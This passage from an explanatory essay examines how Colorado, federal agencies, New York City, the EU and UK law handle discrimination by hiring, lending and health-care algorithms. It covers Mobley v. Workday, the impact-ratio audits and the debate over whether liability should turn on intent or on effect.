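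The act requires developers and users to keep records, such as version numbers and logs of changes, for at least three years. An auditor could use these to match the start of a disparity with a software update, but might not learn from them why a developer chose a label. A company could comply with every notice and record requirement without finding out that it was rejecting more Black applicants.

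Effects still matter under Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue both the developer and the user under them, and can still bring any effect claims they allow. The court divides liability by fault, and a developer generally can't use a contract to make its customer pay the developer's share. This gives companies a financial reason to test, though a less direct one than a yearly review.

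The notice and record duties wouldn't cover several systems in which researchers have found bias. Advertising isn't a consequential decision under the act, so the duties wouldn't apply to the delivery of job adverts. The act also exempts most health-care uses by hospitals and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, which would probably include the care-management score. The right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions or scores, so a woman probably couldn't use it to challenge a reference letter that undersold her.

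In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the act with California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, but then require either an opt-out or a human appeal. They make an exception for a hiring tool that assesses only ability and "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating". An employer presumably needs some evidence of this to rely on the exception, so California rewards testing with a lighter procedure.

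### Intent returns in enforcement

Colorado companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation of the new act if the attorney general thinks correction is possible. The attorney general can skip this period for a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The department that drafts the rules has also promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the department had not defined "knowing and repeated violations", and asked for the rules to state that it means "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance rather than isolated errors". "Systemic" here describes the conduct that deserves a penalty, whereas in popular use it describes harm that nobody in particular is to blame for. EPIC, a privacy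 organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

For now, the attorney general can't enforce the act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request, and the order expressly covers laws that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. If the state adopts its rules on 31 December, xAI files four weeks later, and the court rules on 1 April, the attorney general could not act on anything a company did before 16 April. The order doesn't stop private discrimination suits.

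### Federal agencies have withdrawn, but the statutes remain

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact, which left workers to sue on their own. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began rewriting its lending rules to exclude claims based on effect. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December.

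An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring effect claims under several of them:

| Federal law | Effect claims by private plaintiffs |
|---|---|
| Title VII (race, sex, religion and national origin at work) | Yes. Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees; courts disagree about job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes. The text covers standards that screen out disabled people |
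| Fair Housing Act | Yes, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed; the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | No. The Supreme Court ruled them out in 2001 |
| Equal protection under the Constitution | No. Plaintiffs must prove intent |

Even though the EEOC has stopped investigating effects, a company can't safely stop measuring them, because a future administration could resume investigations and states have their own laws. But the change reduces the chance that anyone will discover a problem, because federal investigators could demand records of how the software treated everyone, which a rejected applicant can't see.

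The administration has been more active against slanted answers. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This is another rule about intent. A company that ordered its chatbot to favour one party would plainly break it, but if the model picked up that preference from the web, the company would break the rule only if somebody meant to put it there. The separate truthfulness requirement may cover some unintended preferences. The order lets suppliers demonstrate openness by disclosing system prompts, which reveals written instructions but not learned prejudice.

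A second order, in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order singled out Colorado. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its AI against their reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's revised act. A company might avoid deceiving consumers by disclosing what it had done.

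EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive, and that the FTC has no authority to override state law in this way. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* adds that even the original Colorado law did not expressly require companies to "embed ideological bias", despite the December order's allegation. The revised act seems an even odder target, because its main duties are to tell people about a decision and keep records.

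Many scores are also hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. When the manufacturer of the care-management software added health to the label, the new scores weren't less truthful than the old ones, because they predicted something different.

### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs, and he alleged that Workday's screening tools had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. The case has become the main American test of whether the seller of hiring software can be liable for the software's effects.

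Mobley originally claimed that the discrimination was intentional and that it had unlawful effects. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intent claims because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let the effect claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* lists the claims that survived the ruling as disparate impact by race, disability and age, under three federal statutes.

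In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. She did so even though the applicants had applied for different jobs at companies that may have used the software differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes Lin's answer that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to deny them notice.

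Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring effect claims at all. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, partly because a key clause refers to how an employer classifies its "employees". A California district court ruled the opposite way in 2017. Workday said that decision had been undermined by a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, which stopped judges from deferring to agencies over ambiguous statutes. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and the age claim survived.

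In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law for applicants across the country because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. HR Dive reports that she also let one plaintiff claim discrimination based on asthma and having survived cancer. Lin had previously rejected that claim, but the plaintiff's new complaint linked her failed job applications to screening based on medical leave and treatment and recovery patterns. Lin dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures in its own hiring.

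The latest ruling came on 6 July 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) reports that Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims because doing so would not move the case forward. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

For the disability claim, which was about effect, the plaintiff had to explain how an apparently neutral fact, such as an employment gap for medical treatment, could count against people like her. She didn't have to show that an engineer had thought about cancer. An intent claim required facts about what Workday's staff meant to do, which an applicant who has seen only rejection emails is unlikely to have.

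### New York City requires a number but no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires neither intent nor a finding of discrimination. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have had an independent audit of the tool within the past year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates:

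impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor has to do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 900 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
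| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 70 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

Under the federal four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. The ratio is 0.89 for women as a whole compared with men and 0.81 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, so both comparisons pass. The problem for Black women appears only in the table that combines race and gender.

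The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 30% and 20% give 0.67, while rates of 90% and 80% give 0.89, although the gap is 10 percentage points both times. In the second case, the tool passes even though it rejects one group twice as often as the other.

Local Law 144 doesn't include the four-fifths guideline, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might lead to a lawsuit under another law. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would have missed iTutorGroup's alleged age limits and could not settle the age claim against Workday.

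There is little evidence that employers have complied. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether theirs count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit was required.

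Enforcement hasn't resolved the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants who never receive a notice may not know that software was involved.

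### European law looks at the data and doesn't require a motive

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

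The duty applies whether or not anyone meant to discriminate, and especially to data in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. Providers must also consider where the data came from and what it is "supposed to measure and represent". A company that used spending to represent medical need would have to confront that assumption if it asked whether the data measured illness, rather than only checking the bills for errors. The act would give an auditor a better starting point than a list of software versions.

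Direct discrimination in UK and EU law also doesn't require intent. It means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the person responsible doesn't need a hostile motive, or even to know that the treatment is discriminatory. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as cases of indirect discrimination.

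In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council offered free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so only he had to pay. The council had wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

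Adams-Prassl and colleagues apply this reasoning to algorithms. If a model marks people down for a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, its owner may be directly discriminating, even if a training program found the criterion and nobody noticed. For example, a CV tool that penalised attendance at a women's college would disadvantage women because of their sex. A penalty for a postcode would usually be indirect discrimination, because people of several races live in most areas.

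A company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It generally can't justify direct discrimination, except when the discrimination is based on age. So when the Dutch equality body called Facebook's job advert delivery indirect discrimination, it chose the category that gives a company more room to defend itself. If Adams-Prassl and colleagues are right, an auditor should also check whether the system used sex itself or something inseparable from it. The auditor can do this by examining the inputs and the model, without establishing what anyone at the company intended.

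### Should the law require proof of intent?

Supporters of intent rules argue that the law should call someone a discriminator only if they are at fault, because the accusation is serious. A small employer, for example, may have bought a tool in good faith and be unable to inspect it. But American effect law already makes some allowance for employers who are not at fault. An employer can defend a disparity by proving business necessity, and under Title VII a plaintiff can get compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A company may also become more blameworthy over time if it keeps a skew it knows about, as Meta arguably did.

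Intent rules are also clearer, at least for the company. Its managers can know whether they are trying to exclude older workers, but they can't predict every disparity the software will produce. Amsterdam checked and corrected its welfare model, then found a different bias when it used the model on new applicants. No company could guarantee equal results by every definition of fairness, because the definitions conflict. An effects law can reduce this uncertainty by naming the comparison a company must make and rewarding a reasonable response to the result. Texas's intent rule is less clear than it looks, because managers who know about a gap may not know when tolerating it will look like intent.

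A third argument is that effect rules push employers towards quotas, since the safest way to avoid a statistical claim is to make the numbers match across groups. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a case in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have won promotion. An employer can therefore face a discrimination claim whether it keeps a test or abandons it.

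The risk that an effects law will lead to quotas depends on the remedy. Adjusting individual results by race until the groups match is close to a quota. Replacing a label, dropping an irrelevant requirement or correcting missing data is not necessarily like a quota, even if somebody chose the change because it narrowed a gap. An effects law could require a company to look for changes like these that work equally well, without requiring equal numbers. It would still put some pressure on the company to make the numbers match, because matching numbers are easier to defend than a careful explanation.

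Supporters of effect rules reply that intent is often impossible to prove. A prejudiced designer can use a proxy to hide the prejudice, and even an honest institution may lose its records, as the Dutch tax authority did when an employee deleted searches by nationality. Requiring proof of intent then protects whoever kept the fewest records. But a disparity can also come from schools, housing or another employer, and it would be unfair to hold the current employer responsible for all of it. The business-necessity defence helps here, but only if the employer can show why it needs the requirement that causes the disparity.

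They also point out that intent doesn't change the harm, as with the patients who waited longer for a kidney. This is a good argument for repairing the system and compensating people, but it doesn't follow that accidental and deliberate discrimination deserve the same punishment. A court can make a driver pay for an accident without convicting the driver of murder. It seems reasonable to use effects to decide when an institution must investigate and repair a system, and intent to decide how severely to punish the institution.

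Algorithms may make both laws about intent and laws about effect easier to apply. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that a manager may not know why they rejected an applicant, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different name on the application. With a trained model, an investigator can change an input and see how the output changes, or retrain the model with a different label and measure the result. The investigator can also examine people's choices of label, inputs and training data separately from the model's scoring.

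This works only if the company has kept those things and must hand them over, so Kleinberg and his colleagues want rules that require companies to preserve them. Texas lets its attorney general request relevant documents but imposes no general duty to create them. Colorado will require a change log, which might show that a developer replaced a hiring model on 3 March. But without the old model and its training data, an investigator could not test that model on the people it rejected on 2 March.
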